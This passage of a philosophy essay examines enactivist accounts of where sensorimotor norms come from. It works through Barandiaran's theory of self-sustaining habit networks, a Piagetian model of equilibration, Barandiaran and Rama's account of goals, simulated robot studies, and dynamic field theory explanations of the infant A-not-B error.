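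However, trial and error selects behaviour by a standard that something else has set. The simulated agent's behaviour also came from a long process of selection, but its standard of success was the researchers' scoring rule. Engineers could train a missile by trial and error, and its movements would then have a learned function much as the batsman's do. The batsman's eye movements were good or bad depending on whether they helped him to track and hit the ball, and that mattered because he was playing cricket. This objection doesn't apply to evolved functions, because natural selection needs nobody to set a scoring rule. But the standard for evolved functions is what helped ancestors to reproduce, which tells us little about one man's gait. Barandiaran's complaint about traits too new to have a history also applies to both learned and evolved functions.

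The perceiver's present aims are a more direct source of norms. They explain why a fast squeeze is better for one sponge sorter and a careful one for another. O'Regan and Noë come close to this view when they tie mastery to purpose. In a note on machine awareness, they add that they would credit a chess computer with more awareness if it could lose on purpose to avoid upsetting a child. Taking a standard from people's aims may be harmless in a theory of how they see, but as an explanation of where norms come from it leads back to the circularity that Rowlands described, because aims represent what they are aims for. Relying on aims also leads to the wrong verdict, or at least an incomplete one, on the walker, who meant to get to work and did. To count his stride as a failure, we would have to give him a further aim of walking smoothly, which he may not have had until the shoes made it difficult.

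A defender of the theory might say that mastery needs no outside source of norms, because by definition it comes in degrees. O'Regan later described mastery as implicit knowledge of how currently possible actions would change sensory input, which a perceiver can have without moving. An error would then be a mismatch between the change a perceiver is ready for and the change that occurs. This account explains the example of the new glasses, and it fits the example of the stiff soles better than the appeal to aims does.

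But being ready for the right changes is different from doing well. The fairground ride and the missile could be equally well attuned to how their images shift, while needing to behave differently. Engineers could also give the missile a component that predicted each shift and registered mismatches, but nothing would make a mismatch bad for the missile. And if mastery is knowledge of what would happen, Rowlands's circularity returns.

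Buhrmann and colleagues avoid the circularity by treating mastery as the gradual shaping of an agent's tendencies, and they argue that nothing in their agent's network represents the contingencies it exploits. But they appeal to past experience and goals to describe how these tendencies develop, so they still need to explain where the goals come from. A mismatch can be bad for the agent itself only if something of the agent's own depends on avoiding it. Enactivists propose that this is the continued existence of the agent's habits.

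## The enactive proposal that networks of habits set their own norms

In 2003, Ezequiel Di Paolo suggested how a robot might have something of its own to lose without being alive. If it acquired habits and tended to act in ways that preserved them, it would have "a way of life" that disturbances could threaten. A homing missile, by contrast, has nothing of its own to lose when it misses. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, still left open whether habits form autonomous identities beyond the organism itself. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017), in *Sensorimotor Life*, then developed a theory in which an agent is an organised network of sensorimotor schemes. A scheme is a repeatable pattern of coordination between movement and sensation, such as reaching for a cup and grasping it.

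One argument for a separate level of norms is that people can fail at many things without harming their bodies. Someone who plays backgammon badly is no less healthy for it. Barandiaran also imagines a person made thirsty artificially who reaches for a glass of water. The water will do their body no good, but the reach is still a purposeful act that can go well or badly. Monists can reply that reaching serves survival in general, even if this particular reach does not. Pluralists therefore need a positive account of where the other norms come from, and theirs begins with a definition of habit.

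### The definition, clause by clause

Barandiaran (2008), quoted in *Bringing Forth Within* (2020), defines habits as "self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor coordination" that form when two kinds of stability come to depend on each other.

If a habit is a pattern of coordination, it spans the whole loop of movement and sensation. The walker's habit includes how the pavement pushes back and how he adjusts, so it is more than an instruction stored in his brain or a movement of his legs. Buhrmann and colleagues use "coordination" for patterns that contribute to a task. If Barandiaran meant it that way, his definition would already contain a norm, so the argument works only if a coordination is simply a pattern that recurs reliably.

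One of the two stabilities is that of "a particular mode of sensorimotor engagement". It can be seen within seconds, as when the walker treads on a loose paving stone and recovers his stride. The other is "the stability of the mechanisms that generate it", which change over weeks or years. These mechanisms include connections between neurons, muscles and tendons, but also parts of the surroundings. Barandiaran and Rama count tools and spatial arrangements among the supports that behaviour itself can produce. For example, people use a footpath across a lawn because it is clear, and their walking keeps it that way.

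The definition also requires the two stabilities to be "dynamically coupled", and repetition to reinforce the pattern. The knee-jerk reflex is not a habit in this sense, because its stability doesn't come from being repeatedly triggered. A vinyl record reliably produces the same tune, but it doesn't qualify either, since each playing wears down the groove.

Practice can maintain a habit without the habit maintaining itself, as a toy equation shows. Let w be the strength of a habit's supports, and suppose that they weaken at a rate equal to w. If a man walks only because his job requires it, practice adds strength at some fixed rate c:

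dw/dt = c − w

The strength then settles at c wherever it starts. He could stop for a year, go back to work and end up with the same habit, because the job maintains it. Now suppose that stronger supports lead him to enact the habit more often:

dw/dt = 2.5w²/(1 + w²) − w

If w starts above 0.5, it rises or falls towards 2, but if it starts below 0.5, it falls to zero. The habit now has a tipping point that depends on its own strength, much like the simulated cell of Barandiaran and Egbert. A defender should therefore choose carefully among the walker's habits. His job may explain why he walks every day, but it doesn't determine how he places his feet. If practice makes one way of placing them easier, and he uses it more because it is easier, his stride is a better candidate for a self-sustaining habit than his commute.

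### From self-sustaining habits to norms

The argument from habits to norms has six steps:

1. Enacting a habit strengthens the structures in the brain, body and surroundings that support it.
2. Without enactment, these structures weaken.
3. The habit therefore has viability conditions, and it will disappear if they fail for long enough.
4. A person's schemes also depend on one another.
5. The network of schemes therefore has viability conditions of its own, and an act can help or harm it.
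6. What helps the network to continue is good for it, and what harms it is bad for it.

Enacting a habit may strengthen some of its supports but not others, and which ones is an empirical question. Exercise, for example, builds muscle but wears out shoes. The evidence on supports in the brain is mixed. Repetition alone had little effect on blindfolded people drawing lines in Thorndike's experiments, but in mice a dopamine signal reinforced repeated pairings of sounds and actions.

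The claim that disuse weakens the supports is also empirical, and more depends on it. Di Paolo and Thompson require the processes of an autonomous system to be precarious. If a skill survives decades of disuse, its supports do not depend on it, so the skill fails this requirement. A defender could limit the proposal to habits that do decay, but then some of our most familiar skills would have no norms of this kind.

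Given these two claims, the conclusion that habits have viability conditions is mostly conceptual. As the toy equation shows, it also needs the premise, usually left implicit, that stronger supports make enactment more likely. Barandiaran suggests that a habit may need surroundings that offer the regularities it relies on, and repetitions that come often enough. The repetitions may also have to stay within a certain range of variation, beyond which the habit may split or vanish. Experimenters could in principle measure these limits for a particular habit.

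How far schemes depend on one another is also an empirical question. Two habits that both require a beating heart depend on the body, but not necessarily on each other. Schemes form a closed network only if they depend on each other, for example because one creates the situation in which another can occur, or because practising one maintains another. These dependencies must also form loops. In a simple chain, where each scheme only prepares the next, the last could disappear without affecting the others.

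If the schemes do form loops, the network can survive some changes and not others. Di Paolo and colleagues write that each enacted scheme can have "positive or negative consequences for the viability of the whole". The "can" matters because most people could presumably stop scratching their left ear without affecting anything else they do. A network may have norms even if many of the acts within it make no difference to those norms.

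The last step, from "it helps the network to continue" to "it is good for the network", is neither an experimental finding nor a logical consequence of the others. Enactivists take the same step for the cell, and this gives pluralists their best argument. Enactivists justify the step for cells by saying that a cell lasts only through its own activity, without mentioning chemistry. Anyone who accepts that reason for cells but rejects it for habits must point to a relevant difference between them. Monists think they can, because a network of habits doesn't build the body it relies on. Those who deny that self-maintenance yields norms reject the reason in both cases.

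### Why one habit is not enough

If the argument works for networks, it seems to work for a single habit as well. Barandiaran accepts this only in part, granting a single habit only a mild sort of identity. Barandiaran and Rama compare such a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that deepens it. They also say it is more like a parasite than a subject.

The comparison with a parasite is apt because a lone habit would have a crude standard of success. Nail-biting would succeed whenever it made further nail-biting more likely, whatever happened to the person's hands or to everything else they did with them, and it would fail only if the habit weakened. In a network, a habit can thrive at the expense of others, so an act can be good for the habit but bad for the network. Restricting norms to networks also means that fewer things would qualify as having them, though critics think too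 many still would.

Habits in a network can compete, cooperate, follow one another or form parts of larger habits. *Bringing Forth Within* gives the example of somebody washing their hands at bedtime. Picking up the soap is a scheme within the activity of washing, which belongs to the longer pattern of getting ready for bed. The longer patterns largely govern the shorter ones but leave them room to adapt. If the soap slips, the person reaches for it again because they are still washing their hands. The slip is a failure in relation to the washing, even if it doesn't affect how well the person picks up soap in future.

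Proponents say that a network must preserve its "coherence", meaning its ability to compensate for disturbances and rearrange its schemes so that organised behaviour continues. Coherence in this sense does not require logical consistency or freedom from conflict, since a person may be inclined both to run and to rest and still behave in an organised way. For agency, Barandiaran also requires that behaviour come to be regulated mainly by the need to preserve the network, instead of by whichever habit is strongest.

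This condition matters because a norm should guide behaviour, and a network might persist by luck without any such guidance. If tensions between habits prompt adjustments that relieve them, the network can respond to its own state, which the simulated cell could not do. But whether human habits work like this is a question for psychology and neuroscience, and Barandiaran admits that it is hard to determine in detail how far patterns in a real brain depend on one another.

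Barandiaran sums up the norm in a maxim modelled on Kant's imperatives: "behave so as to sustain your capacity to behave". The agent need not have this thought, since the maxim describes what the regulation of the network achieves when it goes well. Organised behaviour is at stake, and Barandiaran calls its irreversible loss "mental death", which could in principle happen while the body went on living.

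The maxim leaves much open. It doesn't favour the walker's old stride, because he could adopt a different one and be just as capable. His first morning in stiff shoes can still count as a failure, because he had to watch his feet and could do less of what he normally did on the way. On this reading, he recovered when walking stopped interfering with his other habits, whether or not his old stride came back. The failure was very slight, however, because his capacity to behave was never in danger. There is also no counterpart, for a network of human habits, to the normative field that Barandiaran and Egbert calculated for their cell.

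New habits pose another difficulty. A baby who crawls well already has a working set of habits, and a norm of preserving them would seem to count against the falls and frustrations of learning to walk. *Bringing Forth Within* therefore objects that maintaining an identity is different from producing one. It suggests adding a tendency towards "optimal grip", Merleau-Ponty's idea that skilled people keep adjusting until their relation to the situation feels right. Di Paolo and colleagues instead use Piaget's equilibration to explain how new schemes arise. If optimal grip is needed as an independent norm, then self-maintenance isn't the source of all sensorimotor norms, and the enactive proposal is weaker than it first appeared.

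### Goggles and artificial limbs

Barandiaran's examples include goggles that invert the visual field and adaptation to a prosthesis. The goggles leave the body as healthy as before but disrupt many schemes at once by changing how visual input varies with movement. The wearer may reach in the wrong direction, misjudge a step and struggle to pour a drink. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Austrian psychologist Ivo Kohler reported that people who wore such goggles long enough learned to get about in them. On the enactive account, the network loses much of its coherence and then regains it by reorganising.

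A new artificial leg changes the body's side of the sensorimotor loop. It may support the wearer's weight well, but the old timing of hip, knee and foot no longer works, and the signals from the lower leg are gone. A surgeon could judge the fitting a success on the first day, while the wearer's habits of walking, turning and climbing stairs were still disrupted. Each habit has to change in a way that allows for changes in the others, as we'd expect if they form a network.

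These examples show that behaviour can break down and recover while the body stays healthy, but they don't settle whose standard the breakdown violates. The person in goggles wants to pour the drink into the glass, so we can explain the failure by their aim. The network account is more convincing when it explains the loss of something the person never had in mind, such as an easy turn of the head. It also fits the disorientation that follows a severe breakdown, when a person may still carry out fragments of old activities that no longer make sense together. Di Paolo and colleagues write that until a new frame emerges, "we are world-less". But a critic could describe that state as distress at having so many plans frustrated.

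### Why the surroundings belong to the network

The examples also suggest that a network of habits extends beyond the brain, because changing what the eyes see, or changing the leg, is enough to disrupt it. Early enactive theory had trouble explaining this because Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the nervous system as a closed network in which neural activity leads only to more neural activity. In their account, the surroundings could disturb this network but had no part in its organisation.

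Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch illustrated the idea in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Bittorio, a cellular automaton made of a ring of cells that are each either 0 or 1. The ring encounters a random mixture of 0s and 1s, which can change the states of some cells. With a suitable updating rule, the ring responds differently to odd and even sequences of disturbances. Varela and his co-authors concluded that Bittorio picks out a domain of significance from a random background.

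But Bittorio cannot act on its surroundings. It has no movements for its input to vary with, and its random surroundings would offer no regularities to exploit anyway, so a habit in Barandiaran's sense could not form there. Varela later revised his account. In a passage quoted in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling* (Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran, 2016), he held that the closed activity of the nervous system maintains stable relations between sensing and moving. He did not model this, but Barandiaran and his collaborators have tried to.

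### A robot and its passive twin

Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, simulated a two-wheeled robot that climbs towards the source of a stimulus, such as a light. Its "brain" is an extended version of an equation that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985 to describe how people coordinate rhythmic movements of their two hands. The variable φ is the difference in phase between two oscillators, which stand for a sensory and a motor region. With the constants that Aguilera and colleagues chose, it changes at the rate

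dφ/dt = 1 + s(dη/dt) − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ

where η is the strength of the stimulus at the robot's position and s is the robot's sensitivity to changes in it. The wheels turn at speeds proportional to cos φ and cos(φ + 5). The phase difference therefore moves the robot, the movement changes the stimulus, and the change in the stimulus alters the phase difference.

When s is below about 2.4, the robot advances in a corkscrew path. Its path is most direct at 2.5, and at higher values it approaches in slow spirals. The equation for the brain alone cannot explain these changes, because without input φ has one stable value, 0.11, whatever the sensitivity. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because the isolated brain has one equation and the complete system has three.

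A fairer comparison uses a twin with the same brain, which receives exactly the same input as the robot but whose own activity moves nothing. If the surroundings matter only as a source of input, the twin's brain should behave like the robot's. Without noise, it does. Near the stable state, the twin's phase difference φ* is

φ*(t) = φ(t) + Ae^(−8.87t)

where A is the gap between the two at the start. This gap halves about every 0.08 seconds, so the twin soon matches the robot.

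The result changes when small random disturbances affect each brain separately. Aguilera and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.0001 to each brain, so the difference between the two sources of noise had a variance of 0.0002. The gap between robot and twin had a variance of 0.00123, about six times as much, and its fluctuations became correlated over time, which makes them hard to filter out. The robot can offset a disturbance by moving, because its next input depends on what it has just done, whereas the twin's own disturbances do not affect its input.

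In a further test, they recorded how fast φ changed at each of its values over 10,000 simulated seconds. The robot produced a distinctive shape, which they call the dynamic signature of its climbing, while the twin produced a blurred version of the isolated equation's curve. To sample many situations, however, they reset the robot to a random state every 20 milliseconds, which is too short for the gap between robot and twin to close. The blurred curve therefore shows how the twin behaves when its state keeps falling out of step with its input. It doesn't show that a twin in step would behave differently from the robot, so the test is weaker evidence than it appears that identical inputs can have very different effects.

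The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a pattern of brain activity may need a closed loop to withstand disturbances. Barandiaran's claim about the world is also modest, in that he counts the way sensation varies with movement as part of the network but doesn't insist on including the objects that movement acts on. Under Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure, the footpath across the lawn can belong to the network because grass would cover it if people stopped walking there, whereas the robot's light lies outside the network because it would shine without the robot.

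Aguilera and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and say the result does not carry over directly to real brains. The robot has no habits, since they set its constants by hand and nothing in it changes with use.

### A robot with changing preferences

Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling*, gave a simulated robot connections that change with experience. It has three oscillators, one responding to light A, one to light B and one driving the wheels. The phase θᵢ of each oscillator changes at the rate

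dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Iᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is its natural frequency, Iᵢ its sensory input and Kᵢⱼ the strength of its connection with oscillator j. Each oscillator has a preferred phase relation to the others. While it stays close to this relation, its incoming connections remain fixed, but if it strays too far, they begin to change. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached a steady light and ignored a blinking one.

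When Aguilera and colleagues offered the best robot two steady lights, it went to the same one for several trials and then switched. Over 1,000 trials, its choices correlated with those up to about 20 trials away. They then froze the connections to see whether the preferences depended on them. When they froze them while the robot had a preference, it chose the same light every time. When they froze them during a switch, it went to either light, depending on where the lights were, and its choices no longer correlated.

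The patterns among the oscillators changed with the robot's preferences. One pattern appeared in trials 3 to 8 and again in trials 50 to 58, and the robot was choosing light A in both periods. These distinct patterns disappeared when the robot received random noise instead of input that depended on its movements. Noise is a weaker control than a recording because it lacks the structure of real input, so in the 2016 study Aguilera and colleagues gave a twin of this robot the same signal that the coupled robot received. They found that the coupled robot still had temporarily stable patterns that the twin lacked. They also found that the robot responded to its surroundings quickly but acted on them over longer periods, which they connect with the asymmetry that agency requires.

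Barandiaran treats the patterns as nodes in a network and the transitions between them as links. Three oscillators are enough to produce dozens of patterns. If patterns vanished and links weakened beyond repair, the robot would lose its capacity to behave, so researchers can examine the "coherence" of this network. Aguilera and colleagues measured how strongly fluctuations on different timescales influence one another. Their index averaged 0.49 for the coupled robot and about 0.03 for the one receiving noise. But Aguilera (2015), in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, cautions that measures of complexity alone cannot identify an autonomous organisation.

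The robot meets part of Barandiaran's definition of habit. Approaching light A can keep the oscillators close to their preferred relations, which leaves the connections that favour light A unchanged, so the behaviour and its mechanism stabilise each other. But the definition also requires reinforcement through repetition, and the rule for changing connections does not strengthen a preference each time the robot acts on it. The robot stays near the preferred relations through its own activity, but the evolutionary algorithm selected those relations using a scoring rule that rewarded robots for staying near them. The researchers therefore decided in advance what would count as success.

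## How sensorimotor schemes fail, adjust and reorganise

Infants give up crawling for walking, so a network of habits must be able to change as well as preserve itself. Piaget spent much of his career trying to explain how such changes are possible, and enactivists have taken up his answer.

### One infant and many objects

An infant with a scheme for grasping can reach for a small wooden block, close her hand round it, lift it to her mouth and let it go, after which she is ready to reach again. If she does the same with a slightly larger block, Piaget would say she *assimilates* it, meaning she fits a new object into a scheme she already has. A large ball is harder, because her fingers slide off it and it rolls away. After many attempts, she starts to spread her fingers earlier and bring in her other hand. She has *accommodated* the ball by changing the scheme to suit it. *Equilibration*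 is the process in which assimilation and accommodation together bring her behaviour to a new stability.

Piaget wrote a scheme as a chain of steps:

A × A′ → B; B × B′ → C; C × C′ → A

In this case, A is reaching and A′ is the object's position; B is closing the hand and B′ is the object's resistance; C is lifting and releasing the object and C′ is its weight and feel. The last step leads back to the first, and for Piaget a scheme is stable when its cycle closes in this way.

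With the ball, the tension is between the infant and an object, but her schemes can also conflict with one another. If she needs one hand to prop herself up, she has only one left for the ball. A scheme can also conflict with her behaviour as a whole. Piaget called resolving all these tensions equilibration, though he studied the fit between a scheme and the world in much more detail than the other two.

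Each solution also creates new possibilities. In Piaget's best-known example, a baby who has learned to feed at the breast is given a bottle, adapts her suckling to it, and ends up with two related schemes. Because she can hold the bottle, she can now feed in new positions and run into new difficulties.

### When a scheme holds and when it breaks down

In *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (2014), Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues turned to Piaget to fill a gap in O'Regan and Noë's theory of perception. If we can perceive only what we have some mastery of, it is hard to see how we could learn to perceive anything new. Plato's *Meno* raises a similar puzzle about how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that mastery comes in degrees and that new skills grow out of old ones. An infant can learn to hold a ball without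 knowing how in advance if she has a grasp that works on blocks and nearly works on the ball.

They restate Piaget's chain in the terms that Buhrmann and colleagues had used for sensorimotor contingencies. A now stands for a set of paths through sensory and motor states, such as all the slightly different ways in which the infant reaches. A′ is the set of paths that the relevant parts of the environment take at the same time. A complete scheme, O, is then

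O = A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′

Unlike in Piaget's notation, each arrow here leads to a state of both the infant and the environment, because the two produce it together.

An infant assimilates an object if two conditions hold. Under the *stability condition*, her movements and the object's responses keep each other within the right sets. When she squeezes a block, for example, its resistance steadies her fingers. Under the *transition condition*, each step leads to the next, as when a firm grip leads to a lift.

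Piaget described two kinds of disturbance, obstacles and gaps (or "lacunae"), and Di Paolo and colleagues define them as failures of these two conditions. The ball is an obstacle because the infant's grip never settles. A wide bowl might present a gap. She grips the rim firmly with one hand, but when she lifts, the bowl tips over instead of coming to her mouth. Her grip is as good as ever, but it doesn't lead to what usually follows. The definitions apply whether the trouble started with the bowl or with a tired arm, because she encounters only its effect on what she is doing.

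To accommodate the ball, something has to change in the infant or in her surroundings. At first, reaching for the ball leads to a slipping grip, ⟨e, e′⟩, which lies outside B × B′. Suppose that changes in her nervous system then lead her to try a two-handed squeeze, b₁, which meets with the response b₁′. This is not one of her old grips either, but it does lead to a lift. Her set of grips grows to

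B₁ = B ∪ {b₁}

and the cycle closes again. With practice, two-handed grasping may become a separate scheme, while the one-handed scheme continues in a modified form. The walker in stiff shoes might similarly finish the week with two strides, one for each pair of shoes. People can also accommodate a disturbance by changing their surroundings. In the cold, as Di Paolo and colleagues point out, we put on warmer clothes instead of growing fur.

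They also argue that accommodation always involves some randomness, because if the infant already had a sure and fixed method of dealing with the ball, the ball would not have been a real disturbance, however much she seemed to struggle. But this shows only that she can't have a guaranteed remedy. She could try her existing grips in a fixed order, without any randomness, and still find that none worked.

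Ivo Kohler's experiments with distorting goggles support the claim better. The wearers' deliberate strategies for correcting fast grasping movements did not last, and their reaching improved gradually through repeated, more or less random attempts. They also adapted piecemeal, so a wearer might see a car in the right place and moving in the right direction while the letters on its number plate still looked reversed. We would expect this if each perceptual skill has to reach its own equilibrium, but not if the brain makes a single correction to the whole visual image.

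### What remains of Piaget

The dynamical version keeps Piaget's view that learning starts from existing schemes and reorganises them, but it does not need his fixed stages in the development of children's thinking. The skills an infant can acquire next depend on those she already has, so everyone follows a slightly different route, although similar bodies and social surroundings limit the differences. Di Paolo and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which Kostrubiec and colleagues taught people a new pattern of coordination. If the new pattern was close to one a learner already had, the old pattern shifted gradually towards it; otherwise, the learner's repertoire changed abruptly.

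Di Paolo and colleagues consider maximal equilibrium, in which a scheme would already allow for every possible obstacle and gap, unattainable. Even well-practised coordinations are only temporarily stable, since each has to give way to the next. They also do not think that learning must always tend towards maximal equilibrium, because this depends on how the plastic changes come about. And they allow for strategies that do not form a cycle and take their norms from elsewhere, such as the organism's survival or the standards of a craft.

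They report no simulation, and their diagrams of looping paths are illustrations. They acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, in part because it doesn't specify the mechanisms of plasticity. They show that Piaget's ideas can take a form compatible with sensorimotor theory, but whether infants learn this way is a separate, empirical question.

Accommodation also requires a standard, because the infant has to recognise that an attempt has failed and then keep better attempts over worse ones. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that some of these standards must be the agent's own, because a designer's standards cover only the situations the designer anticipated. They suggest that the agent's own standards could come from survival or from the closure of the scheme. They also write that an agent's many abilities must eventually depend on biological viability, which brings them closer to monism than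 defenders of separate sensorimotor norms would like.

Closure is too easily achieved to be the only standard. Suppose the ball rolls away at every attempt, and the infant crawls after it, reaches for it and knocks it away again. Reaching, knocking and crawling now form a closed cycle, and a stable one if she enjoys it. By the standard of closure, she has succeeded in chasing a ball. We can say she failed to grasp it only if we know she was trying to hold it, and we can't learn this from the formal account, because it takes the division of her behaviour into A, B and C as given.

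### Why a goal cannot be just an attractor

Enactivists therefore needed an account of goals. McGann had already complained in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose* (2007) that they offered none covering social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama proposed one in 2025.

Barandiaran and Rama start from a popular idea in the science of complex systems, that a goal is an attractor. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves towards from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a valley. This would explain how behaviour can tend towards an outcome without the future causing the present. But they object that if a goal is simply an attractor, any state an agent ends up in is its goal, and the agent can never fail. Since all organisms die, their primary goal would be death. A system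 also stays in an attractor once it has reached it, whereas we usually lose interest in a goal once we have achieved it.

The first objection is too strong, but a weaker version succeeds. Facts about where a system tends to go don't determine where it should go. A landscape can have several valleys, and a ball can roll into one when we wanted it in another, but the shape of the landscape doesn't make either valley the wrong one. Similarly, the stability of the infant's chase doesn't show whether she wanted to hold the ball she was chasing.

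Barandiaran and Rama instead treat goals as second-order constraints. A constraint is anything that limits or biases what the parts of a system can do. Walking to the fridge and taking out a snack are both schemes, whereas the goal of having a snack is a tension between the present situation and one that would satisfy the goal. This tension shapes which schemes the person enacts. They compare it to the slope of an elastic blanket on which a ball is rolling. The ball's weight deforms the blanket and so changes the slope ahead, much as our actions change what we are inclined to do next. Unlike the ball, an agent also holds parts of the blanket in place for long enough to get past obstacles, and lets the slope change when the goal has been reached.

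Barandiaran and Rama still describe goals as attractors, although temporary ones, so they need something else to explain failure, and they use the way goals depend on one another. For example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass, and needs to find both. The ginger ale could come from the fridge, a shop or a café. If the fridge has none, the guest can try the shop. If every source fails, the goal of drinking ginger ale fails too, and the guest has to find another way to meet whatever further goal it served, such as feeling at ease among the other guests. The self-maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation is at the top of this structure, and simple coordinations that need no further means are at the bottom. They call the structure a heterarchy because goals in real life do not form a neat hierarchy.

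On this account, the infant who knocks the ball away fails if holding it was a means to a further goal, such as putting it in her mouth, that remains unsatisfied. This improves on closure, but it leaves open what gives the further goal its authority. If the answer is always the self-maintenance of the whole network, losing one ball hardly matters.

Barandiaran and Rama define error more locally, as an "incoordination" in which schemes or goals that rely on one another fail to fit together. When someone opens a fridge, for example, opening the hand relies on the arm having moved towards the handle, which relies on the legs bearing the person's weight. This definition shows clearly where the breakdown occurs, but it doesn't by itself explain why the breakdown is bad. The steps of an assembly line also rely on one another, yet nothing is bad for the assembly line. The account of goals therefore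 depends on the earlier argument that a network of habits has norms because it sustains itself.

### Three requirements for goal-directed behaviour

Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for behaviour to be teleological, or directed at a goal of the agent's own. One is *initiation*, meaning the behaviour must take shape in relation to the goal. If someone finds a 50-euro note on a walk, the walk was not aimed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. The goal may come to shape the behaviour gradually, and outside events may contribute.

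The behaviour must also allow for *modulated execution*. A person walking to a shop adjusts to gusts of wind and loose stones, and takes another route if the road is closed. The person may never come across a closed road, but must be disposed to deal with one.

Most of the novelty lies in *meaningful termination*. If the behaviour succeeds, the agent should stop and move on to something that makes sense given its other goals. If it fails, the agent may adjust its approach, like a darts player correcting their aim, or switch to a different method. It may also repeat the action, but only some repetition is goal-directed. Knocking several times on a door is a sensible way to get someone's attention, whereas a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is no longer responding to results. Finally, the agent may give up. Unlike a machine halting, this counts as abandoning a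 goal if it leaves some trace, such as frustration or relief, and leads coherently to another goal.

The homing missile meets the second requirement but not the third, because it has no other goals that missing the aeroplane could affect. Engineers could build a machine that tried again, changed its method and then moved on to another task. Barandiaran and Rama would still say that its goals belonged to its designers unless they arose from a precarious network of schemes. The requirements describe what purposive behaviour looks like, but an agent could apparently meet them all without having purposes of its own.

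The third requirement is also hard to reconcile with their account of habits. They write that the goal of a "raw habit" is to repeat or sustain itself. But behaviour that merely repeats itself never reaches a point of success at which it could stop, and they doubt that behaviour which continues regardless of success is goal-directed. Perhaps a raw habit has a norm but no goal. That would fit their comparison of a lone habit to a parasite, but they could then no longer describe a conflict between a habit and a goal as a conflict between two goals.

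### The infant who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on an error that Piaget made famous. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three repetitions, the adult hides the toy at B, again in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A.

Infants are more likely to make the error the more often they have searched at A. Older infants make it only after a longer delay, about five seconds at ten months compared with three at eight months. Infants do better at B if they are allowed to stand instead of sit, and they make no robust errors when they only have to look. In one experiment, Gavin Bremner moved infants to the other side of the table after the trials at A, which put B on the side of their body where A had been. They searched on that same side and found the toy.

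In most respects, the infants' behaviour meets the requirements. They set out to get the toy, and other studies suggest that they can adjust on the way. Infants change course when their target moves, and find other ways to reach a destination when they meet a steep slope or stairs. After searching in the wrong place, they look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Some repeat the error over several trials before correcting it, while others become frustrated and give up.

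This evidence comes from many different experiments, however, and Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find hardly any record of what infants do immediately after finding A empty, which is the evidence most important to the account. Experimenters usually start a new trial at that point. Some psychologists told them privately that infants sometimes go straight from A to B.

On this account, the error is a lack of coordination between several schemes. The infant may look towards B while moving towards A, because a memory of the toy at B competes with a motor memory of the earlier searches. Whether the search at A is a failure depends on which part of the network we consider. It fails as a means of getting the toy, but succeeds as a repetition of the habit of going to A. It may even be useful for the network as a whole. Barandiaran and Rama mention a 2006 proposal by Clearfield and colleagues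 that infants have to go through such errors to develop flexible behaviour.

The account has the advantage of being able to distinguish these standards. But we ordinarily say that the infant made a mistake, not that her habit succeeded while her attempt to get the toy failed, and we need a reason to give getting the toy priority. Barandiaran and Rama call it the more complex and articulate goal. That may be true, but a more complex goal doesn't necessarily matter more to the network. They add that the infant acts purposively but without full intentional control, since she can't yet reshape the competing tendencies to suit her goal.

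### Explaining the error without norms

Piaget thought the error showed that infants do not yet conceive of objects as independent of their own actions. Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained it instead by the way reaching unfolds in time. They drew on dynamic field theory, a mathematical theory of how neural activity can settle on a decision. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives its basic equation as

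τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′

Here u is the level of activation for a reach in direction x, and τ sets how fast it changes. Without input, activation decays to a resting level h, which is below zero. S is the input from the surroundings and from memory. The integral adds the influence of other directions on this one. The function σ ensures that only strongly active directions have much influence, and w makes them excite their neighbours and inhibit directions further away. A peak of activation that rises above the threshold can therefore sustain itself and suppress competing peaks, and this peak is the decision to reach.

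Every reach to A leaves a memory trace that adds to later input at A. When the experimenter draws attention to B, a peak of activation forms there but fades during the delay. The experimenter then moves the objects within reach, which raises activation everywhere, and the infant reaches in the most active direction, which is usually A after a delay of a few seconds.

Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009), in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, drew a new prediction from the theory by simulating infants who received six cues to A and then two to B. They varied the strength of the cues and ran each condition 300 times. Without a delay, returns to A became gradually rarer as the cues grew stronger. With a three-second delay, returns stayed common over a wide range of strengths and then dropped suddenly, because only a very strong cue produced a peak that could sustain itself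 until the reach.

They then tested 108 nine-month-olds with two brown wooden discs that stayed in view throughout. The experimenter picked up one disc and waved it to show its underside, which was plain brown, brightly patterned or fitted with flashing lights. Each of the six combinations of underside and delay had 18 infants.

| Underside of the disc | Never returned to A, no delay | Never returned to A, three-second delay |
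|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 0 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Brightly patterned | 9 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Flashing lights | 10 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The delay made a clear difference only for the patterned discs. With plain discs, every infant went back to A at least once even without a delay, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Clearfield and colleagues did not know how strong each cue was on the scale of their model, and three kinds of disc are too few to trace the predicted curves. But the results support the prediction that the effect of a delay depends on the strength of the cue.

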